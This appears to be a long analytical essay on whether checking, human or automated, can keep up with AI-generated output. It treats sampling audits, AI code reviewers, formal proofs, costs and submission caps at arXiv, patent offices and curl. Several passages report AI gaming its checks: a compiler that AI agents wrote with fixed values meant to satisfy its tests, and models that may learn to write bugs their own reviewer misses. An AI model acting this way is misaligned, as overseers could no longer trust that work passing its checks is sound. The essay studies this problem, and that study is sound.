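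The comparison sets a machine's top speed against a person's working day, but the load ratio depends on how much output reaches the reviewer. A software team can reduce that amount by switching its agents off for the afternoon, though a competitor may keep its own running. A journal can't stop authors from submitting papers, so the mismatch is most severe in the fields that Naito describes.

### Must a person inspect every item?

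The third step of the regress puts a person at the end of the chain but leaves open how much that person has to read. Instead of repeating the checker's work, people could validate the checker by reading a random sample of the items it has passed and counting the faults.

If people read a random sample of 3,000 items that the checker passed and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the passed items is faulty. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample that size would contain no faulty items only about 5% of the time. At five minutes an item, the reading takes 250 hours whether the checker has passed a million items or a billion, so the regress of checking the checkers would end in a fixed amount of human work.

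Naito's partial answer is that in high-loss fields the number of serious failures matters, not the rate. A fault rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 faults in a million items and 10,000 in ten million. If an institution can tolerate no more than 1,000 faults a day, that rate is acceptable at a million items a day but not at ten million.

| Items passed a day | Highest tolerable fault rate | Clean sample needed | Reading time |
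|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The sample now grows in proportion to volume, but it is still only 0.3% of one day's items, and the institution need not repeat it until the checker or the incoming material changes. AI systems change often, however, and a lower tolerance for faults requires a much larger sample. If only 10 faults a day are acceptable, the institution needs a fault-free sample of 300,000 to vouch for a million items a day. Sampling also does not improve the checker. If it shows that the checker is not accurate enough for the volume, the institution must improve the checker or pass fewer items.

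Planting known errors takes less reading. Naito suggests this as a periodic audit of human reviewers, but it works just as well for an automated checker. If a checker catches 360 of 400 planted faults, its recall is about 90%, plus or minus three percentage points. But people plant the faults they can think of, which may not be the ones the checker misses.

Catalini and colleagues object to AI checkers mainly because a checker can't see the errors it shares with the producer. They assume that the two share many errors, so that approvals pile up while quality falls. The size of the overlap has to be measured, but people could expose it by reading a random sample, provided that they can see the faults. Often they can't yet. Sampling reduces the number of items people read, but not the time it takes to learn whether each one is sound, which for a business strategy can be years, even if someone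 reads only one out of 10,000.

Whether checking only a sample of outputs satisfies accountability depends on what an approval is supposed to mean. A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that the claims in that filing have support, and a low average error rate across the firm's other filings is no defence. An insurer, by contrast, cares about that average. In February 2026 ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent, after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had certified it using simulated attacks. Nobody listens to every call, and the insurer covers the agent based on its tested risk profile.

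Article 14 seems closer to the insurer's approach. As Naito describes it, the article calls for people who can monitor a system's operation and detect and address anomalies, which need not mean reading each output. Catalini and colleagues go further and call sampling inevitable. They expect doctors and engineers to spot-check the machine's work and sign it. Of the two arguments that checking will be outrun, Naito's is stricter. It holds best where each decision affects a particular person, such as a patent applicant or a litigant, and where even a few failures are too many.

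### How far tools can cut the time

In Catalini and colleagues' formula, the cost to verify can fall towards zero. They propose better monitoring, which could shorten the wait for feedback, and better tools, which could let experts check more per hour. They are pessimistic because they expect computing power to improve faster than tools for human reviewers, although the same computing power helps to build those tools.

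Naito gives a reason to expect a floor on reviewing time. Reviewing an item involves triage, judgement and response. Triage means working out whether a statement is, for example, a report of fact, an inference or an opinion, and so which standard applies. Judgement means applying that standard. Response is the follow-up work, such as drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a software patch. If the three take 10, 20 and 10 minutes, a tool that removed the judgement would only halve the total. More accurate AI may even add to the response work, which grows with the number of outputs that reviewers accept.

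The split is invented, since nobody has measured the real one, and AI could also take on triage and response. Naito replies that somebody would then have to check the AI's triage and response. This is the same regress as before, and sampling is again an answer where the institution can tolerate an error rate.

Reviewing an item takes some minimum time as long as a person has to open it. A tool that cut review time from five minutes to 30 seconds would be a remarkable success, but growth in load would cancel the gain in 8.8 years at 30% a year, and in little more than two years if load grew as fast as accepted code per engineer did at Anthropic. A reviewer who saves time by reading a summary of a code change instead of the change itself can catch only the faults that show up in the summary, so someone has to validate the summarising tool as another checker.

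### Measured and assumed premises

The case rests on firmer evidence about output than about checking.

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI does more, and longer, tasks | Measured. Murray reports that scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year |
| Volume grows where anyone may submit | Measured for preprints. For patents, one month's surge in Japan |
| Less time per item makes review worse | Measured for patent examiners, who search less and grant weaker patents |
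| Young workers lose ground in exposed jobs | Measured, as a 16% relative fall in employment |
| Reviewers' expertise declines as a result | Assumed |
| The human cost to verify falls more slowly than the cost to automate | Assumed |
| AI checkers share most of the producer's blind spots | Assumed |
| Review time per item grows | Assumed. Naito also reports results without it |

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of their model's parameters from data. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that people do less hands-on work as AI becomes more capable. The model's conclusions depend on these assumptions. Testing its central premise would require yearly records of the cost of checking the same kind of item to the same depth, which neither they nor Naito has. Naito adds that the argument would lose its force if AI stopped improving,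 or if mechanical checks covered a growing share of the output.

### What its holders propose

None of these authors thinks being outrun is unavoidable. Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms pay for the damage their agents do, through liability rules or compulsory insurance, which would raise verification budgets. They also want public registries of failures, so that firms can learn from each other's mistakes. For the missing juniors, they propose practice on simulated office work. In the earlier example, a junior who has lost 500 hours of hands-on work a year would need 500 hours of equally good practice to gain as much experience as before. They concede that this remedy is limited, because AI can learn to do any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

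They also propose tying the amount of AI work to the amount of checking. Suppose a firm leaves half of its agents' work unchecked, and a tenth of that half departs from what people wanted, so that 5% of all the work is harmful. If the firm tolerates 50 harmful tasks a day, it could let its agents do 1,000 tasks a day. If it checked three quarters of the work, it could let them do 2,000. Where checking fails altogether, the agents should fall back on cautious defaults.

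A cap of this kind needs someone who controls the volume. A firm can impose one on its own agents, but a patent office that must accept whatever arrives needs rules for the people who submit. Naito proposes limiting what they can send into review. Monperrus would instead remove people from the process, arguing that the only stable arrangement is for AI to do both the writing and the reviewing.

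## The view that checking can grow with generation

Naito's proof assumes that checking capacity grows by a fixed amount each year. That assumption would not hold for an institution that followed Monperrus and gave both the writing and the reviewing to AI. AI checkers run on the same chips as AI producers, so whatever expands one can expand the other. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a constant share of that capacity went to checking, checking capacity also grew 4.6-fold.

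Trębacz describes the aim of OpenAI's work on code review as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, and calls the alternative the "oh no zone", where nobody has reliable control.

### Searching and refuting

In a December 2025 post on OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search and many tokens, the fragments of text that models process. To show that a proposed change is wrong, they say, a reviewer usually needs to test only a few specific suspicions.

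Suppose an agent has to make an online shop accept discount codes. It must find the files that handle prices, choose among several designs, implement one, and start again if that breaks something else. A reviewer can check what the finished change does when a customer enters the same code twice. If the price drops twice, the reviewer can tell that the change is wrong without knowing how to write a better one.

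This asymmetry applies only to finding faults, because code can pass every test and still be faulty. A checker can therefore find many faults with little compute and still be unable to show that the code it passes is correct. In OpenAI's own trial, the reviewer found a large share of the severe problems that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms.

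OpenAI uses the same underlying model, Codex, to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues expect it to improve at both tasks in parallel. Some training experiments support this expectation. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own answers made it about as good at answering as ordinary training did. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the producer and checker both improved when they trained together, but the checker's error rate rose when it stayed fixed while the producer improved.

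Even if checking and generation improve together, checking may not stay ahead. A model that gets better at finding bugs may also get better at writing bugs it can't find. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean, direct way to measure whether Codex learns to game its own checks. They rely on proxies, such as comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in code written by people.

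### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task whose results are easy to check.

The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In Wei's account, this works best when a task has five properties:

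- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The score closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- Scores come in degrees, so that a slightly better solution earns slightly more.

The problem of fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five properties, and Google's AlphaEvolve system has found an improved solution by guessing and checking. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar argument in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Karpathy considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well, because it determines how much a model can practise.

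If AI improves soonest at tasks that come with a quick check, the output that grows fastest may also be the easiest to check. This is the law's most encouraging implication for keeping pace, but it assumes that the check used in training is still available when people use the model. A new research problem, for example, lacks the answer key that an old mathematics competition problem has. Trębacz and colleagues draw the same distinction for code. Checks during training can use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer must work with ambiguous code and incomplete specifications.

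A model may also learn to pass the check without doing the task properly. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) gives the example of a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks. He says that it contains fixed values meant to satisfy its test suite, and that it won't work as well on other programs.

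The law also concerns what AI does well, but people use AI to generate plenty of material that it produces only passably. Wei points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Yet essays are among the easiest things to produce in bulk, and much of what journals and patent offices receive is prose of this kind.

The other implication is that hard-to-check work remains. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits most people takes years, so a model gets little practice at it. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's work, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. This result fits the law, although work can be hard for AI for other reasons.

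Automating the easy checks may therefore reduce reviewers' workload by less than it reduces the number of items they check. Suppose 80 of 100 items take two minutes each to check and the other 20 take an hour each. Automating the 80 quick checks removes 80% of the items but only about 12% of the checking time.

### Moving the work to the specification

Some hard checks become easy if people do work in advance. Wei notes that an answer key or a thorough test suite takes effort to write once and can then be used to check any number of solutions. Formal proof extends this idea. Someone states in a formal language what a program must do, the producer has to supply a proof that the code does it, and a proof checker checks the proof.

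The obstacle to proving software correct used to be the labour involved. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) recounts that proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a person-day per line. He expects AI to take over this work. If a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so nobody needs to read the proof or the code.

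De Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, describes an early example. With little human guidance, Claude converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. To know what Claude proved, a person only has to understand that statement, the specification, which would also apply to other rewrites of zlib. The human work therefore grows with the number of specifications and hardly at all with the amount of code.

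Someone still has to notice what a specification leaves out. For example, the theorem about zlib would also hold for a program that made no file any smaller. The saving also depends on reuse, which a patent office can't expect because every application is supposed to describe something new.

### What falling prices buy

AI checking is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At such rates, a check that is too expensive today may cost less than a hundredth as much in two years.

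Generation gets cheaper too, however. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a day on AI-written code changes at $10 each, and an AI reviewer checks each one for $1. The reviewer passes 5% of the changes on to people, who spend five minutes on each and earn $60 an hour. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year and the firm keeps spending the same amount on generation, its daily figures develop as follows:

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
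|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 13,000 | 169,000 |
| Cost of generation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of AI checking | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Human reviewing time | 4 hours | 54 hours | 704 hours |
| Cost of human reviewing | $250 | $3,250 | $42,250 |

AI checking continues to cost a tenth as much as generation because the price of both falls at the same rate. Whether checking keeps pace depends on how much effort it takes to check each change relative to producing it, and on how much human time is still needed. After two years, the firm spends almost four times as much on human review as on all its AI.

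Falling prices help checking more when something other than cost limits the amount of output. If the firm needed only twice as many changes after a year, the same $1,000 would buy 6.5 times as much checking per change. OpenAI's trial suggests that the extra checking would mainly reduce false alarms, which would save human time.

The 13-fold figure describes the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, but a checker may have to keep up with an improving producer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured list prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for the models' capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year. Without that adjustment, the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, since new models tend to cost about as much as the ones they surpass. An institution that always buys a checker near the frontier would therefore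 get a better one each year without paying less per token.

### The race between error rate and volume

Checkers may not need to improve if AI systems make fewer errors. For example, if the volume of output doubles while the error rate falls to a third of what it was, a checker that catches the same share of errors as before will miss a third fewer errors.

Naito's example of an agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves shows that harmful approvals can rise even as checking becomes more accurate. If the agency used to receive 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approved 2% of them, it made 20 harmful approvals. If it now receives 3,000 and wrongly approves 1%, it makes 30. To stay at 20, its error rate would have had to fall to a third of its original level.

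If volume grows by 30% a year, errors per output have to fall by 23% a year to keep the number of undetected errors constant. The error rate would have had to fall by 87.5% in about two years to offset the eightfold rise in accepted code per engineer at Anthropic.

There is little evidence on whether error rates fall that fast. De Moura reported in February 2026 that nearly half of AI-generated code failed basic security tests, and that newer and larger models did not write significantly more secure code. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, reported that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but gave no figures. Error rates on fixed tasks can also be misleading. People give better models harder work, so the error rate on actual requests may stay level while models improve on every benchmark task.

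The share of errors caught may also fall as errors become rarer. Naito cites research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets. If volume doubles and the error rate falls to a third of its previous level, but reviewers miss 40% of errors instead of 20%, the number of undetected errors rises by a third.

An automated checker doesn't lose concentration, but it keeps raising false alarms when faults become rare. The service described earlier produces a million outputs a day, and its checker flags 90% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones. If the service's output triples while the share of faulty outputs falls from 1% to 0.25%, the checker misses 750 faults a day instead of 1,000, but reading its flags takes 5,550 hours instead of 2,400.

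### Independent errors and a shrinking flagged share

Checks that use few resources and faults that become rarer are thus not enough to keep human hours constant. Unless people spend less time on each flag, the flagged share has to fall as fast as volume rises. For the service, the share must drop from 2.9% to just under 1%, which would require reducing the checker's false positive rate from 2% to about 0.7%.

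Adding checkers catches more faults efficiently if the checkers make independent errors. If each catches 80% of the faults, two together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. Each additional checker cuts the misses fivefold, so adding one per item keeps the number of missed faults constant when volume rises fivefold. Checkers with shared blind spots would miss the same faults, which would cancel this gain.

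People who hope that checking can scale disagree about how to make the checker independent of the AI it checks. De Moura wants the checker to be separate from the AI that writes the code, and preferably from the company that sells that AI, while OpenAI uses one model for both jobs. Separation is easier in proof checking because the core of a proof checker is small enough for several people to write their own versions. Lean (2026) lists versions in three programming languages and notes that differences between their results expose bugs that no single version would catch.

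More checkers also raise more false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly flag 2% of sound items, independently, people who read everything that either one flags will read nearly 4% of the sound items. If people read only what both flag, that share falls to 0.04%, but this catches only 64% of the faults.

Trębacz and colleagues decide whether a comment is worth making by estimating its value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

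Suppose that catching a real bug saves $200, checking a comment costs $50 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $20. A comment that is 70% likely to be right is worth $84 on average. If faults become rarer and the probability drops to 20%, the comment loses $26 on average. The reviewer should leave it out, even though one in five such comments would have caught a bug.

Each comment may also take people longer to check as AI reviewers improve. Trębacz once spent an hour on a comment that looked wrong before finding that it was right. Even experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade its reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't their own. If better reviewers leave people with fewer but subtler comments, the flagged share can shrink without saving any time.

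## The view that the inflow must be limited

If people still have to read part of what AI produces, and better checkers don't shrink that part fast enough, an institution can reduce what it receives. The effort of writing used to limit the inflow at most institutions, even though they had never set a limit themselves.

In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories because it was receiving so many written by AI. Schneier and Sanders report that many senders had apparently pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result. AI also removed a limit on submissions to the preprint server arXiv. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) recalls that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it.

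Readers could also learn something about a writer from the effort put into a text. The best evidence in Narayanan's list of lost frictions is a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on the site Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. Employers relied more on applicants' work history. An institution that loses this friction therefore receives more items and learns less from each.

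Schneier and Sanders expect attempts to filter out AI text to become an arms race that the defenders can't win. *Clarkesworld* has reopened and says it can separate human stories from AI ones, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or program can keep doing so. In their view, outlets that want only human writing will have to accept work only from authors they trust. They don't call for a general cap, and would rather institutions use AI tools of their own while limiting fraud.

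Naito objects to any filter that judges content, because an AI judge can make the errors that review is meant to catch, and human judges use up the time that the filter is meant to save. Naito therefore proposes a design called Flow-by-Flow, which counts features of a submission without assessing its quality.

### A score built from counts

The design starts with a score that estimates how much work a submission will cause. For a patent application, the office would count claims (the numbered statements of what the patent would protect), pages and cited references. It would divide each count by the median for past applications in the same field, and treat any result below one as one. The score multiplies the results:

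score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count divided by its median, and each w is a weight. With all weights set to one and invented medians, two applications might score as follows:

| | Median | Short application | Long application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 3 | 50 (5 times the median) |
| Pages | 30 | 10 | 120 (4 times) |
| References | 20 | 5 | 80 (4 times) |
| Score | | 1 | 80 |

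The floor of one stops applicants from offsetting an excess in one measure with a shortage in another. An application with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10. Without the floor it would score 0.4, below an ordinary application's score.

Naito multiplies the features because they interact. An examiner compares each claim with each reference, so doubling both can quadruple the comparisons. But a score of 80 does not necessarily mean 80 times the work, and nobody has tested the score against actual review times. An office could test it using its own records and adjust the weights to fit. Naito would take the medians from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI became common. Otherwise the medians would rise as applications got longer, and the score would stop flagging long ones.

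Patent offices already charge for some of these features, and applicants change their filings in response. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, the number of claims per application fell. But applicants kept the same breadth of protection, so part of the drop came from repackaging claims. In the United States, where applicants pay for claims beyond the twentieth but almost nothing for length, patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Patent lawyers also advise clients to merge several claims into one to avoid fees.

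Fewer claims may still save examiners time. In a study of more than 200,000 European applications, those with more claims took longer to examine, whatever the outcome. Cutting claims saves less time if each remaining claim covers more, which is why Naito's score combines several features. An applicant who cuts claims may then need more pages, which raises the score again.

AI makes such evasion easier because a model can shorten a description to fifteen pages while preserving its scope. Naito expects that applicants will eventually learn to keep every countable feature low, and that the score will then no longer separate heavy submissions from light ones.

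### A cap on hours and a way past it

The second part of the design caps the total time reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week across a team. Unfinished submissions wait until the next week. The cap protects the depth of review even if the score is badly wrong, because if a submission takes longer than expected, the team just finishes fewer that week.

The cap doesn't stop the queue for admission from growing. If demand starts equal to capacity and grows 30% a year, after ten years the institution can admit only 7% of it without building up a backlog. Naito accepts this and argues that an institution should ration openly, under rules that people can contest, instead of letting reviewers quietly read less carefully.

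Each submitter whose identity the institution has verified gets an allowance per period. Submissions within the allowance and below a threshold score go straight into the queue. All others take an "exceedance pathway", which has to meet four requirements:

1. **It doesn't judge content.** Otherwise the problem of AI errors or lost reviewer time returns.
2. **It doesn't take up more reviewer time as more submissions use it.** Otherwise the pathway itself becomes overloaded.
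3. **It costs a verified person time, not money.** A fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude most individuals, and without verification anyone could open more accounts.
4. **It charges for each submission separately.** A single pass that covered a thousand submissions would make the extra ones almost free again.

Claim fees meet every requirement except the third. To show that a mechanism can meet all four, Naito describes one in which people wait at an office that checks their identity. The wait is two hours times the ratio of the score to the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the long application in the table would require a sixteen-hour wait, which the applicant could split into several visits.

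Waiting deters a submission only if the time costs more than the submission is worth. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait deters a speculative filing with an expected value of $50. To deter a filing worth $10,000 at twice the threshold score, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours. A company could also hire people to wait. The pathway would therefore mainly deter bulk filings of little value. Naito does not recommend waiting in practice, because it would most burden people with disabilities, people in remote regions and applicants from poor countries.

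### How much time the design might buy

Naito simulated the design 100,000 times, drawing different values each time for variables such as volume growth and hiring speed, and compared it with an institution that relies only on hiring and better tools. Naito assumed the ranges of these values rather than estimating them from data.

| Case | Flow-by-Flow lasts longer | Hiring and tools alone last longer | Median gain |
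|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 91% | 2% | 3 years |
| Score halves load at first, effect gone after 5 years | 20% | 31% | None |
| Limit per submitter without the score | 16% | 55% | Minus 1 year |
| Volume grows 50% to 100% a year | 100% | 0% | 5 years |

The remaining draws are ties. Under the main assumptions, load typically exceeds capacity in the eighth year instead of the fifth. The advantage disappears in most draws if the score's effect fades within about six years, and Naito thinks applicants may learn to evade it within one or two years. No institution has tried the score, so there is no evidence on how long it would work.

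The poor result for the limit without the score comes from the assumption that running the controls slows hiring. Without that slowdown, the limit never does worse than hiring alone, and it keeps load within capacity for the full 30 years of the simulation if review time per item doesn't grow. Naito therefore recommends starting with the limit and the cap on hours, and adding the score only if people respond by sending longer submissions.

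These results depend on the simulation's assumption that the limit lets total volume double and then holds it there. A real limit on each person would do that only if the number of people submitting also stopped growing.

### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. Gault (2026) lists the steps: in autumn 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science that had not passed peer review; in January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one; and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions grew faster all the same. Monthly counts in RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* imply a rise of 30% in the year to September 2025 and 51% in the year to September 2026.

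On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to read them too. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September. In October it received 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is an increase of 4.4%, compared with an average of about 3.5% a month over the previous year. One month is too short to judge the rule, since submissions also vary with the academic calendar, but there was no sign of a slowdown in October.

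The total can rise even under a cap. For example, a server might receive 1,000 papers a month, with 900 people sending one each and ten people sending ten each. A cap of two per person limits the ten prolific people to 20 papers, and the total falls to 920. If the number of people who send one paper then rises by 10%, the total is 1,010, higher than before the cap. With AI, people who couldn't write papers before now can, so such growth is likely. RMF24 reports that people without advanced training now post solutions to difficult mathematical problems.

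Prolific authors can also divide their uploads among co-authors. A paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so five co-authors can upload ten papers a month between them. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the cap this way.

The total may be the wrong measure of success, however. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. In the example, the cap removes 80 of the 100 papers from prolific senders, which could save a lot of time if those were the hardest to deal with. Only figures on moderators' hours and on delays could show whether this happened at arXiv. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support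 tickets, so it would help to compare that number with later months. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

### What happened after curl stopped paying

An institution can also reduce its inflow by removing a reward. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program included with macOS and Windows, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. By 2025, many of the reports were AI-generated and described flaws that didn't exist.

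According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried milder measures. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its bug-bounty payments on January 31, 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

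At first the number of reports fell. In *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026, a regular email to curl's developers, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions and that some AI-generated junk was still arriving. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left a few weeks earlier, without restoring the payments. The junk then largely disappeared, but Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the number and quality of reports had both risen. By the *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, reports were arriving at just over twice the 2025 rate.

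The workload did not fall as the reports improved. About 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, according to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, so somebody had to rule one out in roughly five of every six reports. The confirmed vulnerabilities also had to be fixed, and few of the people who reported them helped. Stenberg, quoted by Willison, said he was spending hours a day on reports in April.

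Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the change. More than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg that they were also getting more reports of decent quality, which suggests that better AI tools are a common cause. Still, the case shows that removing a reward can't keep the number of reports down when people have other reasons to submit them and AI has made submitting easy.

In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, worked on features they had neglected and continued to support paying customers, and no emergency arose. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely.

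The pause did not remove the underlying flaws. Before the release planned for October 14, the project had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for publication. One was the first it had rated high severity since 2023, and the maintainers brought the release forward to fix it. If the report of that flaw had arrived during a pause, users would have waited longer for the fix.

### Making the producer supply the proof

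curl's declaration form failed because a false answer cost the reporter nothing and the maintainers could not easily disprove it. Signed provenance moves the work to the producer, who has to attach evidence of where an item came from in a form that a computer can check. It works as follows:

1. The producer, such as a camera, a laboratory instrument or a registered author, holds a secret number called a private key. An organisation that others trust confirms who owns the matching public key.
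2. When the item is finished, software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the private key.
3. The recipient's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. Changing a single pixel or comma breaks the match.

Checking a digital signature takes a fraction of a second and no judgement, so it can easily keep up with volume. The industry standard C2PA uses such signatures for pictures and video, and can also record later edits. If a newsroom needs 20 minutes to trace the origin of a photograph, 300 photographs take 100 hours. If 240 of them carry signatures from cameras the newsroom trusts, it only has to trace the other 60, which takes 20 hours.

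A signature proves that the holder of a key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. An author can sign a paper that a chatbot wrote, and a camera can sign a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen. Anyone can also strip a signature from a file, so a missing one proves little. The burden moves to producers only if the institution refuses unsigned items or deals with them last.

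For written submissions, signatures would be more useful for showing who sent a text than how that person wrote it. If each person could register only one key, a user curl had banned couldn't return under a new name, and a limit per person would be harder to evade. The institution would first have to verify people's identities, which costs money and creates personal data it has to protect.

### Access, newcomers and lost work

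Limits keep people out or make them wait. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record each month at arXiv now depends on the moderators' available hours, when it should depend on how much science is being done. A researcher with AI agents running analyses overnight can get from one question to the next in days. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, defends delay, citing a pen-pal app on which letters take longer to arrive the farther they travel.

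Naito answers the objection about access by arguing that the right to submit does not include a right to immediate processing. Hospitals treat everyone but see urgent cases first. When load exceeds capacity, some submissions wait or get a superficial review whether or not there is a rule. This answer is convincing for patents, because an office can record the filing date at once, which protects the applicant's priority over later inventors. It is less convincing for courts, where a delay can decide a case and people have a right to be heard. Naito would exempt urgent proceedings and concedes that a cap per person would be hard to justify for litigants. The answer is also less convincing for arXiv, which screens papers but doesn't certify that they are correct, and so could screen more lightly with less harm.

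Newcomers may suffer most from rules that depend on trust. First-time authors at arXiv need an established author to vouch for them, and an academic email address is no longer enough. In Geekweek's *Coraz więcej artykułów naukowych to dzieło AI. Wydawcy wprowadzili nowe reguły*, Ralph Wijers of arXiv's editorial council says the rule should discourage unqualified beginners from submitting junk. The rule also stops a capable outsider who knows nobody in the field. Accepting work only from trusted authors, as Schneier and Sanders suggest for some magazines, has the same drawback. They also point out that AI gives everyone, including authors whose first language isn't English, writing help that only wealthier people could once afford.

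However, unlimited inflow also hurts newcomers. Naito expects overloaded reviewers to fall back on an author's affiliation and reputation, much as employers on Freelancer.com fell back on work history. Giving everyone the same allowance is fairer than an endorsement rule or a fee, since few beginners have more than two papers a month to submit.

Penalties raise a different problem of fairness. arXiv bans every listed author for one year if a paper contains clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's output. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* calls this harsh for papers with dozens or hundreds of authors, who have to trust one another's parts. Dietterich replies that everyone who signs a paper takes responsibility for all of it. A database lookup before submission would catch many invented references without punishing anyone.

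The remaining objection is that limits keep out good work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, was overloaded in November 2025 and stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy. The pause turned away careful studies of AI models along with poor ones.

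A cap per person does less damage, because authors can choose their best two papers and post a third the following month. But someone who regularly writes five good papers a month would have three more left unposted every month. Such authors could use other outlets, such as Hexagon, a new site that RMF24 describes as a home for AI-generated papers that still need checking. It is also reassuring that curl kept receiving good reports after the payments stopped.

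How much lost work is acceptable depends on what the limit protects. Naito would adopt the full design only where its benefit exceeds its cost to applicants and the institution. The benefit is the yearly harm from superficial review multiplied by the years of proper review gained. If superficial review did $10 million of harm a year and the design added three years of proper review, it would be worth adopting at any cost below $30 million. Naito has not estimated the harm or the cost for any field, and suggests that journals and private platforms try the simpler limits first, since they can do so without a change in the law.

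## Whether checking is cheaper than producing

An institution has less need to limit what it receives if it can check each item with a small fraction of the effort it took to produce. Everyday experience suggests this is often possible. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Complexity theory makes this intuition precise for some problems, but experiments with AI models have had more mixed results.

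### What complexity theory establishes

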